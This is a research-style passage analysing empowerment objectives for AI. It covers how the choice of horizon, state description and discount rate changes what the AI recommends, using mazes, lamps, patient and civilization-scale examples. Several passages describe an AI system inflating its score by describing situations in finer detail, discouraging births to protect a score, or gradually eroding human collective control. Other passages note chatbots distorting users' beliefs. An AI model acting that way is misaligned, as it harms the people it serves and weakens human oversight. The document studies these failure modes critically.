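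The result also depends on which states the designer includes. Without the corridor, the largest gap inside the room occurs at one step instead of two, although the room is the same.

In the wall example, the rule's choice of horizon depends on a trivial detail, the exact number of states that success opens up. At horizons of up to five steps, knocking the wall down scores 2 bits less than leaving it alone, and at longer horizons it scores 2 bits more, so the gap is always 2 bits. If success opened up 65 states instead of 64, the gap would be slightly larger at horizons of six steps or more, so the rule would choose one of those and the agent would knock the wall down. With 63 states, the rule would choose a horizon of five steps or fewer, and the agent would leave the wall standing.

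The one good reason to want a large spread is that an agent that has to estimate its scores can follow large differences more reliably. This makes a horizon with a large spread easier to measure with, but the scores can still measure the wrong thing.

Choosing the horizon at which the actions' empowerment scores differ most can give a horizon that is too short. Klyubin and colleagues, who call the horizon the main free variable of their model, give the example of a predator chasing prey. The chase takes time and energy, which lowers the predator's short-term empowerment, but if it catches and eats the prey, it lives longer and can do more. The predator needs a horizon long enough to include the meal, even if the scores for hunting and resting differ more at a shorter one.

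Anthony and colleagues also doubt that a single horizon would suit most worlds, because different parts of a world may need different ones. But a designer who chose a separate horizon for each place could no longer compare the places, since longer horizons usually give more bits. In the small maze, the corridor's dead end scores 3 bits at five steps, more than the entrance scores at one step. Schneider and colleagues suggest that their discounted sum over many horizons removes the need to fit a horizon to the environment, but a designer then has to justify the discount factor.

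### The smallest context that loses no empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues proposed that an agent could learn which features of its surroundings matter to it by looking for the simplest context that loses no empowerment. Salge and colleagues write this **minimal optimal context** as

K_opt = the context K with the smallest H(K) for which E(K) = E(R)

K is the context, and R is the exact state of the world. E(K) and E(R) are the agent's average empowerment when it knows K or R, and H(K) is the uncertainty about the context in bits. A context with a smaller H(K) distinguishes fewer cases, or cases with less equal probabilities. Several contexts can tie for the minimum.

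Suppose a person is in one of four equally common kinds of room. The walls are blue or white, and the lamp either responds to its two buttons or stays red whichever button the person presses. Specifying the kind of room takes 2 bits. Ignoring the wall colour loses no empowerment, but ignoring whether the lamp works lowers average empowerment from 0.5 bits to 0.32. The minimal optimal context is therefore whether the lamp works, which takes 1 bit to specify, and the rule finds it without anyone having to label the wall colour as useless.

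Klyubin and colleagues tried the idea on a Sony AIBO robot dog. The robot lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, 1,000 times. After each movement, an infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, which for half of the time was a book. The researchers then used a computer search to look for a two-state memory, updated only from the robot's own actions and readings, that raised the robot's empowerment as much as possible. Where knowing about the book made a significant difference to empowerment, the best memories usually raised it nearly as much as direct knowledge of the book would have, and their states matched whether the book was there.

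Klyubin and colleagues made the search much easier by limiting the memory to two states and arranging the experiment so that the book was the only outside factor that mattered. They also chose how finely to divide the head angles and distances, and the robot's empowerment without any context ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits depending on that choice. They say that empowerment has a definite value only once the sensors, the actions, their resolution and the horizon are all fixed.

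The rule also has a more basic problem, which appears if the faulty lamps stay dark instead of showing red. The person has 1 bit of empowerment in a working room and none in a faulty one, so the average is 0.5 bits. If we merge the two kinds of room into one context, the lamp stays dark half the time whichever button the person presses. Otherwise, left gives red and right gives green. The capacity of this channel is also 0.5 bits, because the outcome identifies the button only when the lamp lights.

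Merging the rooms therefore loses no empowerment on average, so the minimal optimal context does not distinguish between them. It gives a person with full control of the lamp and a person with none the same score, 0.5 bits. An assistant that decides whom to help needs the differences between scores, but the rule preserves only their average. The rule was designed to help a robot discover features of its world, and it may still do that well.

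The rule also takes the description of outcomes as given. Applying the same idea to outcomes would mean finding the smallest description that loses no empowerment. For the ten lamps, that description would keep all 1,024 patterns, because in a world without chance, merging any two outcomes that a person could reach from the same state would lower that state's score.

### The scale with the strongest causal structure

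To drop the lamps, a rule has to favour some merged descriptions over the detailed one. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed such a rule in their 2013 theory of **causal emergence**. According to this theory, causal relationships can be stronger in a broad description of a system than in the detailed description it summarizes, and the best scale is the one where they are strongest.

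Their measure of strength is **effective information**, or EI. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records what happens next. Then

EI = the average over all states s of D(effect of s ‖ average effect)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the theorem by Ji and colleagues. If every state has the same effect, EI is zero. If each state leads to its own distinct successor, EI reaches its maximum of log₂ n. EI equals the mutual information between the system's present and next states when all present states are equally likely.

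*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example with four states. From any of the first three, the system moves at random to one of those three. From the fourth, it always returns to the fourth. The next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state reduces this to 1.19 bits on average, so EI is 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises EI to 1 bit.

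Hoel describes EI as the product of size and effectiveness. Size is log₂ n, and effectiveness measures how reliably distinct causes produce distinct effects. In the example, merging halves size from 2 bits to 1 but raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 1.

Channel capacity can't rise this way, because merging outcomes never increases it. In Hoel's example it is 1 bit under both descriptions. EI rises because merging changes how often the experimenter uses each state. EI gives each of the four detailed states a probability of 1/4. When it gives each of the two states in the merged description a probability of 1/2, the fourth state's share doubles and each of the others falls to 1/6. Channel capacity is already the maximum over all sets of probabilities, including these, so the change can't raise it. Hoel makes the same connection and shows that the highest EI over all descriptions can never exceed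 the channel capacity.

#### Lamps and patients

Causal emergence could therefore give a reason to choose one state description over another, which empowerment cannot do. In the room with ten lamps, each pattern of lamps stays as it is until someone presses a switch, so each of the 1,024 patterns leads to itself. EI is 10 bits, the highest possible value, and merging any patterns would lower it, so the rule keeps every lamp in the description. It would merge the patterns only if the lamps flickered at random.

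The rule can also merge states whose differences matter a great deal. Suppose an illness moves a patient between good and poor health, and each month there is an 80% chance that their health stays the same. The description also includes a third state, death, which the illness does not cause. With monthly steps, EI is 1.10 bits for the three states and 1 bit if "good health" and "poor health" are merged into "alive", so the rule keeps good and poor health separate.

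If the analyst instead looks at the patient every two months, the chance that their health is the same as at the last observation is 68%, since it can stay the same in both months or change and then change back. EI for the three states falls to 0.98 bits, while EI for the merged description stays at 1 bit, so the rule recommends recording only whether the patient is alive. The illness hasn't changed, but an assistant that used this description could not distinguish good health from poor health. A designer would need to choose the length of a step before using the rule to choose the states.

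The rule selects for predictability. This is useful to a scientist who wants a simple working model of a cell or an economy, but people often care most about what they find hardest to predict or control.

#### The dispute over equal weights

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), argued that the gain in EI comes only from how Hoel assigns probabilities. In Aaronson's version of the example, seven of eight states lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. EI is 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit after merging the first seven. But the eighth state has a probability of 1/8 before merging and 1/2 after. If its probability is the same in both calculations, EI is the same too, at 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 0.54 bits for 1/8. Aaronson concludes that a fair comparison would use matching probabilities, and that the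 detailed description then always predicts at least as well as the merged one.

Hoel had anticipated part of this objection in his paper. He compared equal weighting to a randomized trial, which sets causes independently of how often they occur in nature, and suggested that nature may sometimes drive a system in a way that matches the broad description. He later replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory.

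Aaronson's point is hard to avoid when choosing a state description. An agent that can put the system in any state can already send 1 bit with the detailed description by using only states 1 and 8, so merging states raises EI without giving the agent more influence. Equal weighting also depends on how someone has divided the world into states, so we can't use a rule based on it to choose a division without relying on an earlier one.

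*A Law of Emergence* (2025) calls the choice of intervention critical and warns that a badly chosen one might reveal more about itself than about the system. Its solution is to fix the probability of each broad state and then spread the probability as evenly as possible over the detailed states. Someone still has to supply the list of detailed states and the probabilities of the broad ones.

Some evidence suggests that causal emergence doesn't depend on EI. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports that Comolatti and Hoel compared EI with other measures of causation, from fields including philosophy and genetics, and found causal emergence under many of them. Merging states can therefore strengthen causal relationships by several measures. To derive the right scale, a designer would also need those measures to select the same merged states. Even then, their agreement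 would not ensure that these are the states people care about.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts two problems with the original theory. It relied on assumptions such as the equal weighting that critics had questioned, and it identified only one scale, although brains and computers seem to work at several. The new version follows a path from the most detailed description to broader ones and credits each step with what it adds. One of its scores combines how reliably causes lead to particular effects with how specifically effects can be traced to particular causes.

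For the patient observed monthly, this score is 0.70 with three states and 1 with two, so the broader description adds 0.30. Both descriptions therefore count under the theory, which is sensible for understanding the illness. But the theory doesn't determine which description an assistant should use when it needs a single list of outcomes. The new version also still weights all the states of a given description equally.

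*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats Hoel's original theory as a special case of a broader framework and proposes a two-part test. The broad states alone should be enough to reproduce the system's behaviour, and each broad state should be an adequate substitute for the detailed states it summarizes. The state "alive" passes the first part, since a living patient in this example always stays alive. Whether it passes the second depends on how much error is acceptable. Knowing that a patient is alive might be enough for an insurer calculating pensions, but a doctor would need more detail.

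### Theories of freedom of choice

Economists and philosophers have studied, without using information theory, when one menu of options gives a person more freedom than another. This is similar to asking how a designer should count reachable outcomes.

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- **No choice.** All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
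- **More is better.** Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks menus by the number of options. Menus of two illustrate the proof. By the first axiom, {a} and {c} offer the same freedom, so by independence {a, b} and {c, b} do too. Similarly, {b} and {d} offer the same freedom, so adding c to each shows that {c, b} and {c, d} do too. So {a, b} and {c, d} offer the same freedom, whatever the four options are. In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks states in the same way, because it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

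*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses axioms of the same family for goal-attainment power, including its own version of independence. Another axiom requires power to add up across parts of life that do not affect each other. If a person can choose among four goals in one part and eight in another, they have 32 combinations. The logarithm meets the requirement because four goals give 2 bits, eight give 3 bits, and 32 combinations give 5 bits. None of these axioms refers to how similar two goals are.

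Pattanaik and Xu regarded counting as too crude, and the usual objection is that it ignores how similar the options are. Suppose one person can travel by train or in a red car, and another can travel in a red car or in an otherwise identical blue one. Counting gives both the same freedom. The first axiom treats the train and the blue car as equal when each is the only option. Independence then requires the two menus to stay equal when the red car is added to each, even though the blue car adds little for someone who already has a red one.

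#### Weighing differences

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, allow for similarity by counting attributes instead of options. Each attribute has a weight, and the diversity of a menu is the total weight of all the attributes that at least one of its options has:

diversity of M = the sum of the weights of all attributes found in M

If "by rail" and "by car" each have a weight of 1, and "red" and "blue" each have a weight of 0.1, the train and the red car together score 2.1, and the two cars together score 1.2. Counting options is the special case in which every option has one attribute of its own, all with the same weight.

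The same method can solve the lamp problem. If each of the four doors has a weight of 1 and each of the 1,024 lamp patterns has a weight of w, the doors score higher when w is below 1/256, but nothing in the theory requires w to be that small. Nehring and Puppe show how a person's judgements about the diversity of different menus imply a set of weights, provided the judgements are consistent in certain ways. Someone therefore has to judge which differences matter before the theory can turn those judgements into weights.

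David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, starts from people's uncertainty about their own future tastes. A person picks a menu now and an option from it later. Kreps assumed that they never prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it. He also assumed that if some extra options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown. Someone who meets these conditions chooses as if the value of a menu were

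V(M) = the sum over possible tastes t of the highest U(x, t) among the options x in M

where U(x, t) is the value of option x to someone with taste t, multiplied by how likely that taste is.

Suppose the traveller is equally likely to want a train or a car, doesn't care about colour, and gets a value of 1 from the right kind of transport and 0 from the wrong kind. A choice between the train and the red car is worth 1, while a choice between the two cars is worth 0.5, the same as having one car. The second car adds nothing because none of the traveller's possible tastes favours one car over the other. If the traveller might care strongly about colour, the second car does add value.

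Kreps's approach explains well why options matter, but it needs a list of possible tastes. A designer could avoid writing the list by assuming complete ignorance about tastes, but that leads back to counting options. If the value of every option is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a menu of k options is worth k/(k + 1), as in Turner and colleagues' measure of power. A menu of the train and the red car is then worth 2/3, the same as a menu of the two cars.

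#### Individuating actions physically

In *A Measure of Freedom*, the philosopher Ian Carter (1999) rejects weighting options by their value. He argues that freedom is valuable partly because people don't know what they'll want to do with it, so a measure of freedom shouldn't depend on which options are valuable. He proposes identifying actions by their physical features, such as where and when they occur. To avoid counting infinitely many slightly different movements, he divides space and time into small units of equal size. The more two actions differ physically, the more units they differ in.

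A physical measure comes closest to a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes, but the size of the units can matter, as the resolution did for the cart and the robot arm. It also counts every pattern of lamps as a different arrangement of matter. Physical size is often a poor guide to importance, since voting for one candidate instead of another may take a pen stroke a few centimetres further down the page.

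Each of these theories depends on a judgement about which differences matter. Pattanaik and Xu's count depends on someone's list of options, Nehring and Puppe's measure on weights, and Kreps's on possible tastes. Carter treats equal amounts of space and time as equally important, a judgement few people would make about their own lives. Weights and tastes at least make the judgement visible, so other people can dispute it.

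### Acting only where all settings agree

If no rule selects the right setting, a cautious designer could consider many settings and have the system treat one place as better than another only if it scores at least as high under every setting and higher under at least one. This would stop the designer from choosing a setting because they liked its result.

In the 13-cell maze, with a single horizon of two steps, the rule ranks 62 of the 78 pairs of cells, and the other 16 pairs tie. The table adds more settings, including two extra state descriptions. One treats the whole corridor as a single place, as someone might who uses it only to get to the room. The other treats the whole room as a single place.

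| Settings that must agree | Pairs with a verdict | Pairs that always tie | Pairs with conflicting rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, every cell distinct | 62 | 16 | 0 |
| One to six steps, every cell distinct | 55 | 5 | 18 |
| The same horizons, also with the corridor as one place | 51 | 5 | 22 |
| The same horizons, also with the room as one place | 30 | 5 | 43 |
| Two steps, every possible description | 10 | 0 | 68 |

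Rows two to four each keep all the previous row's settings. By the fourth row, the rule gives no verdict on more than half of the pairs because their rankings conflict. The rule is better at eliminating bad places than at choosing the best one. With six horizons and every cell distinct, it eliminates all cells except the entrance and the centre of the room, but can't choose between them. With all three descriptions, four cells remain.

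The last row follows from a general result for deterministic worlds. Suppose each of two places offers at least two outcomes, including one that the other place lacks. A description can keep one place's extra outcomes distinct and merge everything else into a single outcome, so that place has at least two outcomes and the other has one. Another description can do the same for the other place and reverse the ranking. At a fixed horizon, therefore, a ranking holds under every description only if one place offers everything the other does and something more.

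An assistant that followed this strict version could unlock a door if doing so left nobody worse off. It would reach no verdict on almost all real projects, since even a new park removes whatever stood there before. A designer can get more verdicts by considering only reasonable descriptions. But in the maze, adding the description that treats the room as one place removed 21 verdicts, so much of the result depends on which descriptions the designer counts as reasonable.

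The designer must also specify what the system does when there is no verdict. Doing nothing by default can be a poor choice when lava is spreading or a disease is getting worse. Asking the people affected may well be the best option, but it leaves them to make the judgement that the rule was supposed to avoid. Averaging the scores over all settings would always give a verdict, but someone would have to choose the weights. With equal weights, long horizons and detailed descriptions could easily dominate the average, because they usually produce larger differences in bits.

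#### Consistency when the model becomes more detailed

A designer could require the formula to give consistent results when someone refines the model, for example by dividing a step into two shorter ones. This would be an alternative to comparing the results of many settings. Heitzig and Potham considered such axioms before settling on the simplest formula for a person's capability, but left them out because the axioms would need complicated extra notation.

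The omission is understandable in a short paper, but these axioms would address the choices that change the recommendations here. They would also be hard to satisfy, because splitting a goal into several wordings raises the paper's plain sum over goals. The model's structure could show whether a person can attain the new goals separately, but not whether the person cares about the difference between them.

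Heitzig and Potham warn in their conclusion that a convenient choice of granularity or goals could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent testing of the whole approach. Requiring agreement across several fixed descriptions would make it harder for a system to raise its score just by describing a person's situation in finer detail, as long as the system could not influence which descriptions were used.

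Their robot is partly protected against such errors because it doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where β sets how strongly it favours high scores. With β = 1, an action that scores 1 bit higher is twice as likely. This limits the effect of small errors, but a poor state description can cause large ones. If the model records every lamp and treats every pattern as a goal, the room with the lamps scores 10 bits and the room with the doors scores 2. The robot would then be 256 times as likely to take the person to the lamps as to the doors.

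## Choosing a horizon and a state description for a civilization

A robot that prefers lamps to doors can harm the few people it serves. An AI system instructed to maximize humanity's empowerment, or to keep it at a reference level, would apply its horizon and state description to everyone, including people not yet born.

### A compulsory 20-year programme

Suppose such a system could start a compulsory programme of education and public service that lasts 20 years. One description of the world covers personal options, which are what individuals can do with their own lives. Another covers collective options, which are what people can bring about together through laws and institutions. While the programme lasts, it lowers personal options from 10 bits to 9, so a person can choose among 512 possible lives instead of 1,024. Afterwards, personal options return to 10 bits and collective options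 rise from 5 bits to 8, or from 32 possible outcomes to 256.

The table gives each score first without the programme and then with it. The end-point score counts only the last year of the period, and the average counts every year equally. The third description adds the two kinds of bits, which is correct if people can combine any personal choice with any collective one.

| What the system counts | End point, 10 years | End point, 100 years | Average, 10 years | Average, 100 years |
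|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal options | 10 or 9 | 10 or 10 | 10 or 9 | 10 or 9.8 |
| Collective options | 5 or 5 | 5 or 8 | 5 or 5 | 5 or 7.4 |
| Both | 15 or 14 | 15 or 18 | 15 or 14 | 15 or 17.2 |

If the system counts only personal options, it has no reason to start the programme at any horizon, and a long horizon only makes the loss harder to see. A system that counts only collective options has no reason to refuse at any horizon. Changing the horizon therefore never reverses the recommendation under either description, but changing the description can, even when the horizon stays the same.

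The horizon changes the recommendation only when the system counts both personal and collective options. The system then favours the programme at horizons of 21 years or more if it measures options only at the end point, and 27 years or more if it averages them over the whole period. But adding the bits together assumes that doubling people's collective options makes up for halving everyone's personal ones. A designer who thinks personal options matter more could give them extra weight, and the 100-year average would no longer favour the programme once a personal bit counted for more than 12 collective ones.

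### Holding empowerment at a reference level

A system that only has to preserve a reference level has no reason of its own to start the programme, but it could permit the programme if a government asked for it. Whether it does depends on the same settings. With a floor of 10 bits on personal options, the system forbids the programme at a 10-year horizon and permits it at 100 years if it measures options only at the end point. If it averages over the 100 years instead, the score is 9.8 bits, which is below the floor, so it forbids the programme. With a floor of 5 bits on collective options, it permits the programme in every case.

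*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Heitzig and Potham, mentions that a robot could treat long-term human power as a constraint, for example by never letting it fall below its starting value, but that this might lead to a problem with no solution. This would happen with the programme if one constraint required at least 10 bits of personal options and another required at least 8 bits of collective options, because starting the programme would violate the first and refusing it would violate the second.

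They also describe a milder constraint, which permits an action if its expected long-term result is at least as good as staying at the present level of power forever. Suppose w is the share of the total discount weight that falls after year 20. With both kinds of options counted and the dip-aversion parameter η set to 1, each year at 14 bits adds twice as much to the sum as a year at 15, and each year at 18 bits adds an eighth as much. The constraint permits the programme when

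2(1 − w) + w/8 ≤ 1, which means w ≥ 8/15.

This requires a discount rate below about 3.2% a year, or below 1.4% if η is 2. The programme violates the constraint at every discount rate if the system counts only personal options, and satisfies it at every rate if the system counts only collective options.

This constraint uses the level of people's options at the moment of decision as its reference. If those options fall for a reason the system failed to predict, the lower level becomes the new reference. A fixed reference level would avoid this, but after a war or an epidemic, people's options might stay below it for decades.

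### What changes over a century

An agent on a grid is still the same agent after 100 steps. The economist Frank Ramsey made a similar assumption in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). To work out how much a nation should save, he imagined a community that lasts forever with a constant population, unchanging motives and no disasters that destroy its savings. An AI system that plans for a real civilization can't rely on any of these assumptions.

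**People are born and die.** If the system counts both kinds of options, people with less than about 27 years left to live lose more from the programme than they gain. Heitzig and Potham's main formula combines everyone's power at each moment before adding up over time, so it doesn't show that some people lose overall. Their alternative order shows this because it calculates each person's lifetime power first. Requiring a minimum lifetime power for every person would then rule out the programme, in order to protect the oldest. They note that the first order is more common in applied welfare economics and the second in welfare philosophy.

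The size of the population also affects the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* points out that Ramsey took future population as given. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, every additional person lowers the combined score, because the formula adds up how far people fall short of unlimited power. If the population doubles and everyone has the same power as before, the score falls by 1 bit. Population growth could therefore push the score below a floor even though nobody had lost power, and the system would have a reason to discourage births.

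Deaths raise a related problem. If dead people are removed from the sum, each death improves the score. If they are kept in the sum with zero bits, then with ξ = 1 each dead person weighs as much as 1,024 living people with 10 bits each. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human will cause difficulties in very large settings.

**Values and institutions change.** A programme of education also changes what people want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures disempowerment as the gap between what a person could have attained alone and what they can expect to attain with an AI adviser, judged by their original values. It leaves changes in those values for future work because they would change the standard used to measure the gap. The original values may be a reasonable standard for one person over a few months,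 but after a century most of the people who held them will be dead.

**The set of possible outcomes grows.** A 1926 description of what a household could do would have left out the internet. A floor that looked safe at first can therefore become very low. If the number of lives that technology makes possible grows by 2% a year, a person who still has 10 bits after 100 years has only 14% of the possible options. Automatically adding every new detail to the description would cause the opposite problem, because trivial outcomes could easily multiply faster than important ones over a century.

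**Model errors compound over time.** Suppose the programme slows the growth of collective options from 2% to 1% a year and the system's model misses this. After 10 years the error is 0.14 bits, which is small compared with the programme's gain of 3 bits. After about 210 years it cancels that gain. A longer horizon includes more of the programme's effects in the score, but the system's predictions of them are less reliable.

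### Losses too slow for a short window

A short horizon can miss a serious loss that happens slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces both, the pressure to serve people weakens. Economic power also shapes politics and culture, so a loss of influence in one area can speed up losses in the others. People might grow richer throughout and notice little of the loss.

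Unlike the 20-year programme, some interventions look better over a short horizon than over a long one. Suppose a set of AI services raises personal options from 10 bits to 11 at once, but collective options fall from 5 bits by 0.05 bits a year because people hand over more and more public decisions. If the system counts both, the total after 10 years is 15.5 bits with the services and 15 without them. After 100 years, it is 11 bits with the services and still 15 without them.

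Reviewing the decision every ten years would not help. At each review, keeping the services for another decade preserves 1 bit of personal options and removes half a bit of collective ones, so a system with a 10-year horizon keeps them every time. After a century, people have no collective options left, although every decision was correct for a 10-year horizon.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that respond to visible crises and lose the staff and skills they need for long-term problems. In the simulation, people's capacity to contest AI decisions passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. A 10-year horizon would miss that point in both cases. The model is illustrative and its dates are not forecasts, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

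A longer horizon won't reveal a loss of influence that the state description leaves out. Sahoo describes a future in which elections continue and representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. A description that recorded only whether elections took place would show no change in that future, whether the horizon was 10 years or 500. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise separates formal authority from effective influence, and adds that deciding which forms of influence matter is partly a value judgement.

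Measuring the loss is also difficult. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that a civilization has no outside reference point for measuring human influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. Some early measurements exist for individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched real chatbot conversations for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Signs of all three became more common over the study period, and mild signs of distorted beliefs reached about 5% of the conversations by November 2025. This is weak evidence about society as a whole, because the sample contained only conversations that users had rated and the study measured the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion.

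The minimum for goal revelation that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend for monitoring could also help detect such losses, but someone has to decide which goals to list and where one interaction ends and the next begins. A person might get what they asked for in every conversation and still lose influence over things that none of the conversations cover.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, collective options might level off at 4 bits instead of falling to zero, and a system that had projected the decline over a century would have needlessly refused useful services.

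### How much should later generations count?

A system that adds up scores over many years also needs a weight for each year. At a discount rate of 1% a year, year 500 has a weight of about 0.7%, so losing all 10 bits of personal options in that year would count the same as losing about 0.07 bits now.

The discounted sum of both kinds of options favours going ahead with the 20-year programme when more than a quarter of the weight falls after year 20. Under the milder constraint, with η = 1, that share must exceed 8/15, or about 53%.

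| Discount rate per year | Weight after 20 years | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 500 years | Discounted sum | Milder constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% | For | Permits |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | For | Permits |
| 1.5% | 74% | 23% | 0.06% | For | Permits |
| 5% | 38% | 0.8% | Almost none | For | Forbids |
| 33% | 0.3% | Almost none | Almost none | Against | Forbids |

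Each rate except 1% has a source. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government gave later generations almost full weight, using 0.1% to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. The economist William Nordhaus, who thought the discount rate should fit the returns people actually earn on investments, used 1.5% for the same quantity. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), macroeconomic models typically use about 5%, while adults' choices imply an average of about 33%, though this estimate is very uncertain.

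#### What belongs in the rate

The rates that Stern and Nordhaus chose are values of ρ in the usual formula for discounting money, which *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) gives as r = ρ + ηg. ρ is pure impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η (unrelated to the dip-aversion parameter) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Only ρ has a counterpart in an empowerment objective's discount rate. A designer should leave out ηg because empowerment is a logarithm, so an extra option already adds less for people who have many.

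Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Derek Parfit considered six arguments for a social discount rate and rejected them all. His general reply was that time correlates only roughly with the things that matter, and that policy should deal with those things directly. If distant effects are uncertain, for example, we should discount them for their uncertainty. An empowerment score already does this, because unreliable influence lowers channel capacity, so adding a discount for uncertainty would count the uncertainty twice.

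The strongest practical argument for discounting is that without it, present people can be required to sacrifice almost anything for future people. By Ramsey's own rule, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300 of it. An empowerment objective has the same problem. If a programme cut personal options from 10 bits to 1 for a century and then raised them permanently to 0.1 bits above their old level, an undiscounted sum would favour it once the horizon extended more than 9,000 years past the end of the programme. Parfit's answer is that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones. A discount rate is a poor substitute for such a limit, because it also makes a large future disaster seem less worth preventing than a small early one, even when preventing either requires the same resources.

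#### Partiality between generations

Stern himself later saw some force in one argument for discounting, that people may reasonably care more about those closer to them in time. In his talk *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, Mogensen quotes Stern as calling it the only ethical argument that "has some traction". Mogensen's paper of the same name suggests that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate partly because they have neglected reasons of this kind.

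Parfit accepted that parents may favour their children over their grandchildren, but saw no reason to favour the fifteenth generation over the sixteenth. He also thought such partiality doesn't excuse grave harms. An AI system that acts for people alive today could share their partiality, but one instructed to empower humanity has no children or grandchildren to favour. If it ran for centuries, it would also have to keep changing which generation it favoured.

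Ramsey noticed that successive generations can share the same preferences only if the discount rate is constant. Suppose people discount the next 50 years at 10% and everything later at 2%. They may then reject starting a programme now but favour a plan to start it in 50 years. When the time comes, people who apply the same rule will reject it again.

Disagreement about the discount rate produces this kind of decline. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* describes how the economist Martin Weitzman derived a falling rate from the differing opinions of 2,160 economists. If half of a population favours 1% and the other half 5%, averaging their discount weights gives a rate of about 3% at first, 1.7% over a century and 1.1% over 500 years. The patient half largely decides what happens in the distant future because the other half gives it almost no weight. A system that averaged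 everybody's discount weights would therefore make long-term plans that it later abandoned.

#### Discounting for extinction

Even people who reject pure impatience usually accept discounting for the chance of extinction, since nobody will have any options if humanity is gone. *The Paradox of Doom* argues that acknowledging this risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. A likely reason is that the same cut in risk adds fewer expected years when the risk is higher. If the risk is 1% a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and cutting the risk by half a percentage point adds another 100. If the risk is 10% a year, the same cut adds about six months. A system that used a fixed extinction rate as a discount factor would have no incentive to lower the risk at all, because it would treat the rate as given. The system's model of the world should instead include the risk as something its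 actions can change.

#### Whose rate?

A designer who looks up the discount rate to avoid an ethical judgement must still choose how to derive it. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, describes two rival methods. One follows citizens' private choices, on the grounds that a democracy should respect them, and the other follows the return on private investment. They agree only under special conditions. The table's 33% and 5% come from similar sources, and switching between them reverses the discounted sum's recommendation on the programme. As *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) says of climate policy, the rate is a choice that researchers make about fairness between generations.

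People may discount the future in their own lives and still think public policy should not. Ramsey's private remarks suggest he cared less about the distant future than his paper recommended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports one explanation, that the remarks expressed his personal discount rate and the paper expressed a rate for public policy. Heitzig and Potham's two discount factors let an assistant account for people's impatience about their own goals without applying it to their great-grandchildren.

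### Floors at several horizons

Since no single horizon or discount rate has a secure justification, a designer could set floors at several horizons. For example, the system might have to keep personal options at or above 9 bits after 10 years and 10 bits after 100, and collective options at or above 5 bits at both dates. These floors permit the 20-year programme but forbid the AI services that slowly erode collective options. The 100-year floor would still forbid those services even if the 10-year floor allowed for a measurement error of half a bit. The 10-year floors also limit how much the system can ask of people now, as Parfit wanted.

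Floors set only at the end points don't constrain the years between them. A 30-year programme starting in 15 years would fall entirely between the two dates, so the burdens it imposed would breach neither personal floor. Applying a floor in every year would cover that period, but each added floor makes it more likely that no action satisfies them all.

In an epidemic, for instance, a lockdown might breach the 10-year floor on personal options, and doing nothing might breach the 100-year floor on collective ones. To choose the less serious breach, the system would need a rule that compares present bits with later ones and personal bits with collective ones, which are the comparisons the floors were supposed to avoid. The floors' levels also matter as much as their dates. Raising the first floor from 9 bits to 9.5 would forbid the 20-year programme, and the theory of empowerment gives no reason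 to prefer either figure.

### Weaker maximization

Heitzig and Potham's robot is more likely to choose actions with higher scores, but it doesn't always choose the highest. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* presents this as a protection against over-optimization. The later paper adds that the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and that full maximization might push those aspects to undesirable extremes.

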